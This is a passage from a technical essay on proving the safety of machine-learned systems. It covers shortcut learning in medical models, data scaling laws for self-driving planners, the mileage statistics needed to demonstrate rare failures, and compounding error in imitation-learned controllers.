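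The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent them home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

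A larger sample wouldn't have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, compared with 10 percent of other patients, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for asthma patients to 5 percent. If all the asthma patients were treated intensively, records of 400 of them would put their risk at 5 percent, give or take about 2 percentage points. Records of 40,000 would narrow that margin to about 0.2 points. Neither set of records would show the 20 percent risk under ordinary care, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to admit a patient with asthma.

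To measure how many asthma patients would die without intensive care, researchers would have to withhold that care from them. Caruana (2017) points out that collecting such data would be unethical.

Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, says the team judged the more accurate neural network unsafe for patients and used logistic regression, a simpler method, instead. The network had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and even if the team could remove it, they didn't know what other harmful patterns the network contained.

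That worry was justified. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with a more accurate kind of readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, such as age or blood pressure, and from some pairs of factors. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Pittsburgh, such models are often as accurate as fully complex ones. A doctor can see that asthma subtracts from the predicted risk, and an engineer can change that one contribution. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) lists other patterns the readable model revealed. Heart disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, presumably because doctors treat those patients urgently too.

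Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients now receive. It needs repair only when a hospital uses it to choose care. The records alone can't show how the model will be used, and the repair depends on doctors who know that asthma is dangerous. He also used expert knowledge to correct the model's estimates for patients over 100, by requiring the predicted risk to move in only one direction with age.

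A badly chosen label can do similar damage. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few of them. The program already predicted spending well, so more records would only have made it better at the wrong task. When the researchers simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

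## How much data rare failures demand

If a model's training examples contain no shortcuts or badly chosen labels, adding more of them should reduce its errors. But in a safety-critical system, dangerous errors must also become extremely rare, and someone has to show that they have. Researchers can measure how quickly errors fall by training the same model on increasingly large datasets. Working out how much testing it takes to show that dangerous errors are rare enough is mostly arithmetic.

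### Diminishing returns

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple end-to-end model on ten sets of NVIDIA's recorded driving, each twice as large as the one before, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The model learned by imitation. It received a picture from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and the next manoeuvre on the route, and it predicted where the driver would take the car over the next three seconds. When trained on all 8,192 hours and tested on roads outside the training data, it predicted an end point that was on average 0.91 metres from the real one.

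They fitted a scaling law to the results, which is a curve that predicts how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows. With H hours of training data, the curve is:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × H^(−0.396)

The error is expressed as a fraction of its value with 16 hours of data. The second term shrinks by about 24 percent each time the data doubles, but the first term never shrinks. At 8,192 hours the curve gives an error of 0.581, and the first term makes up 93.4 percent of that, so even unlimited data could cut the error by only another 6.6 percent.

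| Reduction in error from the 8,192-hour level | Extra hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |
| 6% | several million |
| 7% | impossible on this curve |

Naumann and colleagues calculated the first three rows, and the other two follow from their curve. The real requirements may be higher. When they fitted the curve only to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

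A large fleet could easily collect most of these amounts. If Tesla's 1.3 million cars each drove for an hour a day, they would cover 273,000 hours in less than a day. For a company with that many cars, the floor is a bigger obstacle than the amount of driving.

Some of the error floor is probably unavoidable, because two good drivers in the same place can end up a metre apart after three seconds. The model also contributes to it. When the researchers made the image-processing part of the network about twice as large, the new model reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 percent less than before. For lane changes, it needed 78 percent less. The cap of nearly 7 percent therefore applies to the small network, not to learned driving in general.

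These are all open-loop scores. The researchers also had their models steer in two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane. The average distance before the car left the drivable area grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre. Neither using a larger planning network nor altering the training images to reduce the difference between real and simulated images helped. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the unfamiliar situations that a controller's own mistakes create.

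The test was narrow, with only two scenarios and a deliberately simple model. Still, the result is a reason not to judge progress by prediction error, which kept falling long after the driving had stopped improving.

### Waymo's failures kept falling

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result from Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers, about 55 times as much as NVIDIA's largest set, to train 84 models of different sizes. Each model took in five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven.

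The researchers then gave the models a route and ran 30-second simulated scenarios, in which some of the other road users could react to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or much less of the route than the human driver had. As training computation increased, the number of failures fell towards a constant as a power law, so each doubling removed about the same share of the failures above that constant.

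| | NVIDIA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving data | 16 to 8,192 hours | about 447,000 hours |
| Input | Camera pictures | Road users, road layout and traffic lights |
| Output | One path, as exact coordinates | Many possible paths, made of discrete motion tokens |
| What grew | Mainly data | Computation, with model size and data to match |
| Failure in simulation | Leaving the drivable area | Collision, or progress far from the human driver's |
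| Result in simulation | No improvement after 256 hours | Failures fell as a power law |

Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size and data together, and found that the best model size grew about one and a half times as fast as the best amount of data. With ten times the computation, they estimated that the best model would be about 4.3 times as large and use 2.8 times as many examples. A company that only added recordings would waste some of its computation on a model too small to benefit from them.

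The form of the output may matter too. Waymo's models build a path from motion tokens, selecting each short movement from a fixed list, much as a language model selects its next word. If a driver might either pass a parked van or wait behind it, these models can give each option a probability. NVIDIA's model has to produce a single path, and the path with the lowest average error may lie between the two, where no sensible driver would go. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect that the tokens reduce the build-up of small errors by hiding tiny differences in position.

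Waymo's models received the positions of other road users and didn't have to detect them in images, so the study provides little evidence about how many perception failures would remain.

For safety, the definition of failure matters most. The power law covers all three kinds of failure together, so a model that drives at a more human pace will have fewer failures by Waymo's count even if it collides just as often. The models also spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude in computation, a narrow range for predicting what happens at a failure rate thousands of times lower.

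### Two studies from 2026

Later research suggests that NVIDIA's plateau depended heavily on its model's design. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, trained two types of planner on increasingly large sets of simulated driving data. One predicts a single plan, as NVIDIA's does. The other is a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a plan and can therefore produce different sensible plans for the same scene.

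The single-plan version improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, but the diffusion planner kept gaining about as much from each doubling of the data, up to the largest dataset. With 8,000 additional scenarios, the final system's success rate on 220 short test routes rose from 55.3 to 72.7 percent. It also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which the version with less data couldn't do.

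Holtz and colleagues also raised the success rate of their single-plan version from 36 to 57 percent without new data, by trimming and compressing the map of the surroundings that the planner receives. The planner's open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They think the detailed map had led the planner to rely on irrelevant landmarks, the same kind of shortcut as relying on hospital markers in chest X-rays. The problem didn't show up in the usual score in either case.

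In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a behaviour-cloning model did level off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. A model trained by reinforcement learning in simulation had much lower collision rates with at most 10,000 scenes. It could practise its own driving in those scenes, so the number of recordings is a weaker measure of its experience.

Jeon and colleagues then examined the networks' internal signals to see which vehicles they were tracking. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at picking out the dangerous one among those nearby. Before a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in about the last second, too late to avoid the crash. This was true of both models, although the reinforcement-learning model crashed so rarely that there were few cases to study.

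### From common failures to rare ones

The failures in these studies are all common. A system that fails on more than a quarter of its test routes still makes plenty of ordinary mistakes, and more data or a better design can fix many of them. What happens once only rare failures remain is much less certain.

As a rough illustration, suppose that dangerous failures fell with data at the same rate as the shrinking part of NVIDIA's error, with no floor. Making them ten times rarer would take about 335 times as much data, and making them a thousand times rarer would take about 38 million times as much. Nobody knows whether dangerous failures follow such a curve, but if they do, even a company with a million cars could not realistically collect enough data to make them several orders of magnitude rarer.

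Developers can do better by choosing which data to add than by adding it at random. If a type of event happens once in a million hours, collecting 100 examples through random recording would take about 100 million hours. Tesla's fleet would drive that many hours in 11 weeks if each car drove an hour a day, and the cars could save only the relevant seconds. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that adding rare scenarios improved driving more than adding random ones.

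Training also has to give examples of rare cases enough weight, since neglecting them barely raises the total error. The National Academies committee therefore recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Engineers would first train on a small sample, plot how accuracy grows with more data, and extend the curve to estimate how many examples each scenario needs.

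The committee's method is a sensible way to plan, and it uses scaling laws where they are most reliable. But someone has to list the scenarios, so the method replaces expert-specified boundaries with expert-specified data requirements. Events that nobody thinks of will be missing from both the training data and the tests.

### Miles without a death

Testing is also short of examples. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety and concluded that developers would also need other methods. Their basic calculation assumes that the cars have no failures during testing.

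Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Testers who want 95 percent confidence choose n so that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. That happens when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

n ≈ 3/p

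American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a self-driving car is no worse, testers would need 275 million miles without a death. The same calculation applies to hours or any other trials.

| Limit | Failure-free driving needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes, US drivers (190 per 100 million miles) | 1.6 million miles | 4 weeks |
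| Reported injuries, US drivers (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks |
| Deaths, US drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

Ninety-five percent confidence means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe enough. If a hundred companies each tested a car that was slightly too dangerous, up to five of the cars would pass on average.

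These are also minimum distances. If one person dies during the test, the distance needed to show that the cars match human drivers rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which their 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure silly in a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to go on sale, and that a fleet of 100,000 could provide the evidence only after sales had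 begun (Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

Jones's arithmetic matters now that Waymo's driverless cars have travelled hundreds of millions of miles. But passengers and passers-by take part in such a test before anyone knows the result. Even a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need about eight years without a single failure to show a rate of one failure per billion hours.

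### Confidence before the road test

The 3/p rule leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much difference that knowledge can make. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. To avoid overestimating the car's safety, they started with a few beliefs that engineers could defend and made the least favourable assumption about everything else.

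Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the other 10 percent is the chance that it's slightly worse than human drivers, since that is hard to detect through testing. The odds that the car is safer are then 9 to 1, but 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1.

After 69 million miles, the safer car would have a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the worse one a 47 percent chance. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the car is safe, which is just enough to raise the engineers' confidence that it is safe from 90 to 95 percent (odds of 9:1 to 19:1). They need only a quarter of the 275 million miles. But if they start out only 10 percent sure, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles.

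Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90 percent confidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and above all a simple safety system without machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system, as they can the backup in Sha's Simplex architecture. This is a practical argument for putting learned controllers inside fixed limits, because doing so can greatly reduce the road testing that the whole car needs.

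But the result depends heavily on a strong belief, being 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than people. The advantage also disappears if people die during the test. In one example with 43 deaths, the conventional calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative Bayesian one requires 79 billion.

Aviation has long had this problem. Strigini recalls arguing in a 1993 paper with Bev Littlewood that the limited flying done before certification adds almost nothing to confidence that an aircraft will average no more than one accident per billion hours. They didn't think the other evidence made such claims plausible either. Most large airliners have turned out to be very safe, but regulators have to decide whether a new type will be as safe before it has a record.

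### What an update does to the evidence

The calculations so far assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers of learned systems retrain them often to fix the failures they find. With monthly updates, Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 would drive less than 2 million miles on each version, far short of 275 million.

Whether miles driven before a system was changed still count as evidence of its safety depends on what changed. Changing one number in a written rule has predictable effects, but retraining can adjust every parameter in a network at once. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to training data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behaviour.

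An update can also make a system better on average but worse in particular cases. Suppose that an old version fails in 10 of 1,000 test scenarios and a new one fails in 6, but the old version handled 4 of those 6. The old version's clean record in those four scenarios no longer applies. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping a set of tests across versions and rerunning it after hardware changes too. Tesla's replays of past failures partly serve this purpose, but they can only catch the return of failures that someone has already recorded.

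Zhao and colleagues quantified the loss. They started from the 90 percent confidence described above, assumed that the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, and asked how far the new version must drive to reach the same 95 percent confidence.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

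If engineers are 80 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. This seems absurd, but it happens because they had independent grounds for trusting the old version, such as a verified safety system. In this calculation, they trust the new version only because it's probably no worse. If the same safety system also protects the new version, and they can show that it still works, they can start with stronger grounds for trusting it.

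The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. A company would need good evidence to be 99 percent sure that the roads there are no more dangerous for its software. For learned driving in particular, improving a system conflicts with proving it safe, because constant retraining probably makes the cars safer but leaves each version with a shorter driving record.

### What simulation can add

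Simulation lets testers spend their time on dangerous moments. Suppose a lorry drops its load in front of a car once in every million hours of driving. If the car gets through 3,000 varied simulations of this event without a crash, the 3/p rule gives 95 percent confidence that it would crash in fewer than one in 1,000 such events. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one crash per billion hours from this cause. Showing this on the road would take about three billion hours of driving.

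The calculation holds only if the simulated loads fall as real ones do and the simulated camera pictures mislead the network as often as real ones would. The estimate of once per million hours could also be wrong. And the result covers a single cause, so testers would need similar evidence for every other cause that matters, including any they haven't thought of.

For these reasons, simulated miles can't simply replace real ones. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues, about 36 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If every simulated mile counted in full, Waymo would have demonstrated its cars' safety years ago.

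Even records of real driving can mislead if they lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that allows a planned path or intervenes. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor might make a pessimistic guess to be careful. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

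It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, it may have prevented a crash, or there may have been no danger. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, so some of the uncertainty about simulation also affects the road record.

### What standards ask for

Current standards for road vehicles ask developers for an argument supported by several kinds of evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe four of them:

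- ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Developers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development and testing must be.
- ISO 21448 covers danger without any fault, for example when a working camera can't make out a pedestrian in low sun.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI components and gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument for them.
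- UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence for an autonomous product's safety.

UL 4600 relies on a safety case, in which evidence and reasoning must support each claim about the product. A developer could use road miles as evidence for one claim, simulation for another and a mathematical proof for a third. This fits the statistics of rare failures better than a single mileage target would, but it leaves more to the judgment of reviewers, who can be convinced by an argument that rests on an incomplete list of hazards.

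ISO 26262 also allows some arguments from past use for existing software components. These arguments suit a component that stays the same for years better than a network that its developers retrain every month.

For AI in machinery more generally, the National Academies committee describes designs that combine inherently safe parts, safeguards and predictable human behaviour to keep risk within a stated tolerance. It cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on systems working correctly).

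The committee blames the gap between machine learning and safety-critical standards on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. It wants accuracy verified across all of a system's operating conditions, and a separate team to collect its own test data. But it concedes that some assumptions can't be checked before release. For instance, engineers need examples of new objects to test whether a network can detect that an object is new to it, but they can't know whether those examples resemble the new objects it will encounter.

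Mathematical proof could replace some of this testing, but the National Academies committee judges methods for proving properties of neural networks to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. It notes that researchers mostly compare these methods on small image datasets. For now, engineers need backups for learned components.

Suppose a backup stops all but one in 10,000 of a network's dangerous errors. The network can then make one such error per 100,000 hours, and the whole car will still fail only once in a billion hours. Testers can show that the network meets its limit by driving 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, which would take 100 cars about four months. But to show by driving that the backup misses only one error in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 dangerous errors, which the network would take three billion hours to make. They can avoid driving that long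 only by simulating the errors or by proving that the backup works, and proof is realistic only if the backup is simple.

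## Why feedback control is hard to learn from records

The mileage calculations treat each failure as a separate event. That is reasonable for image analysis, but not for a controller in a closed loop, where one small mistake can lead to larger ones. Engineers call this compounding error.

### Ten percent a step

Suppose the top of a pole is 1 millimetre off balance, and the deviation grows by 10 percent at every step unless something corrects it. Without correction, the deviation is about 12 centimetres after 50 steps. After 100 steps it would be 13.8 metres, so the pole would have fallen long before then.

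More data might make the first error smaller, but halving that error delays the fall by only about seven steps, because an error that grows by 10% per step roughly doubles in that time. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as it often does in statistics, halving it takes four times the data, and delaying the fall by 100 steps would take about 190 million times the data.

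Suppose the controller pushes the pole back by 0.2 times the deviation at each step, so that deviations shrink by 10 percent instead of growing. After 50 steps, an initial deviation of one millimetre has shrunk to about 0.005 millimetres. Even if the controller makes a new one-millimetre error at every step, the total deviation never exceeds a centimetre. The correction can also be quite inaccurate, since any push between 0.1 and 2.1 times the deviation shrinks it.

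The first calculation therefore assumes that the controller hasn't learned to correct at all. Whether it learns depends on what the recordings contain. If an expert keeps the pole perfectly upright in every recording, the expert never has to push. A controller that never pushes would match those recordings, but it would let the pole fall at the first draught. A million more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. Real experts let the pole wobble a little, and the wobbles are the most useful part of the recordings for a learner.

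### Errors that grow with the square of time

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a classical result on how mistakes accumulate when a controller copies an expert. Let ε be the chance that the controller picks the wrong action in a state the expert would visit, and T the number of steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the controller would make Tε of them on average. But one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The average number of mistakes can then be as high as T²ε, and in some problems it does grow with the square of T.

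For example, suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the task lasts 1,000 steps. A run would average 0.1 mistakes if each mistake affected only its own step, but nearly 50 if the first mistake made every later step wrong too.

The researchers tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. They trained a controller on a human expert's laps, and adding more laps didn't reduce the number of falls. The laps were all very similar and contained few examples of how to recover. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a controller that ended up pressed against an obstacle had no example of how to get unstuck.

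Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples from the states the learner reaches:

1. Train a controller on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that controller act, mistakes included.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

With one new lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. When trained by the ordinary method on as many examples, it kept falling off.

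DAgger guarantees that extra mistakes grow roughly as uTε at most, where u is the most extra mistakes one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to the time T. If a wrong action can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. DAgger also has to let a half-trained controller get into dangerous situations, which is acceptable in a game but not on a motorway. Zhao, Liao and colleagues used a milder version of the idea when they retrained a cruise control after drivers took over.

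### When actions are continuous

The T² result counts each action as right or wrong. That works for pressing buttons or choosing words, but a controller's steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. The angle therefore counts as wrong at nearly every step, which makes ε close to 1 and the bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the size of the errors. It assumes that the learner has only the expert's recordings and doesn't know the system's equations.

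Their first theorem concerns systems in which any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Even so, in some problems of this kind, the learned controller's error in use is at least 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's own states (up to a constant and a cap), where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem covers every training method that produces a controller whose action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, apart from random noise with the same distribution in every state.

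The second theorem adds that the magnified error occurs in more than a few unlucky runs, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the number of demonstrations grows.

In the third case, the controller's randomness may vary with the state. Errors can still grow exponentially, but only up to a lower ceiling, and the worst growth happens in rare runs. More demonstrations lower that ceiling, but more slowly than they lower the training error.

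The fourth theorem is the most important for safety. If the system may be unstable when left alone, any method that learns only by watching the expert can't avoid exponential error, even if the controller has a memory, acts randomly or changes its action abruptly. In the examples behind the proof, the error doubles at every step until it reaches a cap, so ten more steps multiply it by about a thousand. If the training error falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations, each extra step requires four times as many demonstrations to keep the final error the same. The proof requires a system described by enough separate quantities, and the number required grows slowly with the length of the task.

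The fifth theorem gives conditions under which ordinary behaviour cloning works. The expert's states must be sufficiently spread out, covering a region smoothly instead of tracing a thin line. The expert must also be able to recover from disturbances, and both the expert's controller and the learned one must be smooth. The error in use then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, even if the system would be unstable without the expert.

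### Two systems, one set of recordings

The proof of the first theorem relies on two systems that the learner can't tell apart. With one choice of numbers, each system has two quantities, p and q, and two controls, u and w.

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5p + 0.75q + u | −0.75p + w |
| System B | −0.875p + 0.75q + u | w |

Both systems settle down when left alone. In each, the expert brings p and q to zero in a single step. If every informative recording starts with p at zero, the expert sets u to −0.75q and w to zero in both systems, so the recordings are identical.

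A controller that copies this and responds proportionally to p must use u = −0.75q + ap for some constant a, and the recordings contain no information about a. Each step multiplies p by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. Since p shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, a must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system A and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system B. No value of a works for both, and the best compromise still lets p grow by about 19 percent a step.

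To complete the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues add a region where the expert's behaviour is hard to learn exactly. The controller's small errors there push p away from zero, which starts the growth.

Doing nothing would have been safe in system A, because the influence of q limits p. Copying the expert cancels that influence. In simulations of a similar system, random control inputs eventually did better than every learned controller. The cloned controller also performed worse in use as training went on, while its score on held-out recordings improved, which is another reason not to trust open-loop evaluation.

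An engineer who knows the equations can avoid the problem by considering only controllers that stabilize the actual system. A few facts from physics can therefore replace data that the expert's recordings would never contain. A controller with a memory may also avoid the problem, because it can apply a push and infer from the result which system it is controlling. For this reason, the first theorem covers only simple controllers.

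### Acting without looking

Many robots now use action chunking, in which the controller predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several of them before taking a new observation. A common argument for this, given in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that a robot that carries out ten actions at a time makes a tenth as many decisions, so it has fewer chances to go off course.

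Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explained more precisely why chunking helps. If the system is stable on its own, it settles while the chunk is running, and the controller can't make things worse by reacting to its own errors. They proved that with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task lasts. The learned controller must be stable in the model of the system it implicitly relies on, but that model doesn't have to be accurate. The robot also has to carry out the chunk, so predicting ten actions and using only the first doesn't help.

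Chunking, or carrying out several actions without checking their effects in between, works badly in an unstable system. It ruined performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It suits robot arms better because a conventional low-level controller often moves the hand to each commanded position, so the learned controller is commanding a system that is already stable. In that case, engineers have already solved the hardest part of the feedback problem.

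The success of chunking only partly supports this theory. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested chunking on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A controller that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. Less compounding error explained part of chunking's success. Another reason was that people react with a delay, so what they saw ten steps earlier predicted their actions best. Chunking also trains one network to predict over many delays, which has a similar effect to combining several models.

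*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested the stability assumption directly by tracking what happened after an error in a robot's actions. Few states could confidently be called stable, and errors often grew. The paper recommends explicitly training robots to recover from errors, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach them to.

Diffusion controllers, which work like the diffusion planner that Holtz and colleagues tested, also do better than plain cloning on the hard example of Simchowitz and colleagues. The expert in that example has only one strategy, so the usual explanation, that diffusion controllers can represent several, does not apply there. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared designs on 28 benchmarks and attributed the advantage mainly to combining injected randomness with computing the action in several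 supervised steps. Such designs can help a great deal in practice, but the fourth theorem still applies to them if the system may be unstable and they learn only from the recordings.

### Making the expert wobble

The other approach is to change the recordings. In the method that Zhang and colleagues studied, a computer adds small random pushes to the expert's actions while the expert is in control. The dataset keeps the action the expert intended, without the push. For the pole, a push might create a deviation of one centimetre, and the expert would respond by pushing back two millimetres, so the data would now include the correction that was missing from the perfect recordings.

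They proved that with this method the error in use grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, rather than exponentially, even in unstable systems, provided that the system and the controllers are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. Random pushes work well because they move the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the learner gets the most examples in those directions.

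Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed catastrophically on HalfCheetah, and the best results came from mixing disturbed runs with ordinary ones. With intended actions and mixed runs, the method performed about as well as DAgger there, though researchers collected all the data at once and never had to let a bad controller act. The method still requires someone to disturb a working system on purpose, which is easy in simulation, but few people would want it done on a passenger aircraft close to the ground. Zhang and colleagues also warn that it may not suit very dexterous robots.

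Disturbed recordings also differ in kind from logs of ordinary operation. NVIDIA's driving models stopped improving in simulation after 256 hours of recordings, possibly in part because ordinary drivers rarely demonstrate a recovery.

*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) shows how small a harmful gap in the data can be. The expert is a formula that exactly cancels the electric field generated by a plasma, the hot charged gas in fusion reactors. The formula requires the detailed positions and speeds of the particles, which sensors can't measure, so a learned controller has to imitate it from quantities such as density. The paper constructs a controller that copies the expert almost perfectly but adds a tiny push to a wave that never appears in the expert's runs. That wave grows by about 29 percent per unit of time.

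Xia and colleagues built this controller by hand for the proof, so training wouldn't necessarily produce it. But the example shows that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee stability. They also proved that if the error is small on the states the learner itself reaches, instability grows only polynomially. A method based on DAgger kept a simulated plasma stable for longer than cloning did. In an ordinary linear system with a finite number of quantities, however, a small enough cloning error does guarantee stability if the expert's states vary in every direction.

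Controllers can also learn by trying actions and observing the results, as robots and drones trained in simulation do. The theorems of Simchowitz and colleagues cover reinforcement learning from fixed recordings, but not this kind of learning.

### Safe records lack dangerous actions

Companies naturally prefer recordings without crashes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* that these recordings can lack the information a controller needs near danger. They trained a model to predict how a simulated vehicle moves around an obstacle, using only runs without a collision. The data contained many examples close to the obstacle, but the steering in them varied little, because a vehicle that steered differently would have crashed and its run would have been excluded.

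As a result, the model underestimated how much steering matters near the obstacle and predicted similar outcomes for safe and unsafe steering, even though a turn of the wheel in the simulation changes the vehicle's heading by the same amount everywhere.

This also defeated a common safeguard, an alarm that goes off when a prediction looks unlike the training data. Because the model predicted a familiar outcome for an unfamiliar action, the average score on one such alarm stayed below its threshold for every size of steering change tested. A safety filter that relied on this model could approve a turn into the obstacle. The training data had a gap like the one in the pneumonia records, which didn't show what happens to asthma patients without intensive care.

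Yu and colleagues improved the alarms by training the model to respond more strongly to changes in control where it had plenty of data. They note that this doesn't guarantee correct predictions for actions that nobody has recorded. For a vehicle like this one, an engineer could write down the steering equation, which holds both beside an obstacle and on an empty road.

### Respect the unstable

Some of the difficulty comes from the system being controlled, whether or not the controller is learned. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell who also taught at MIT, argued in his 1989 lecture "Respect the Unstable" (published as Stein, 2003) that unstable systems are harder to control by an amount engineers can calculate, that their controllers must not fail, and that no controller can stabilize them from every state.

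Stein's main tool was a result by Hendrik Bode about how feedback changes a system's sensitivity to disturbances. Feedback can reduce sensitivity at some frequencies only by raising it at others. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. In a stable system, the reductions and increases balance on a logarithmic scale. In an unstable system, the increases are larger, and the difference grows with the speed of the instability.

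Balancing a stick on one hand shows the effect. A small lean grows at a rate p = √(g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length, so short sticks fall faster. Stein estimated that people can respond accurately to movements of up to about 2 cycles per second, or Ω = 12.6 radians per second. If they spread the extra sensitivity evenly over that range, they amplify disturbances by a factor of e^(πp/Ω).

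| Stick length | Time for a small lean to double | Amplification of disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.22 seconds | 2.2 times |
| 50 cm | 0.16 seconds | 3.0 times |
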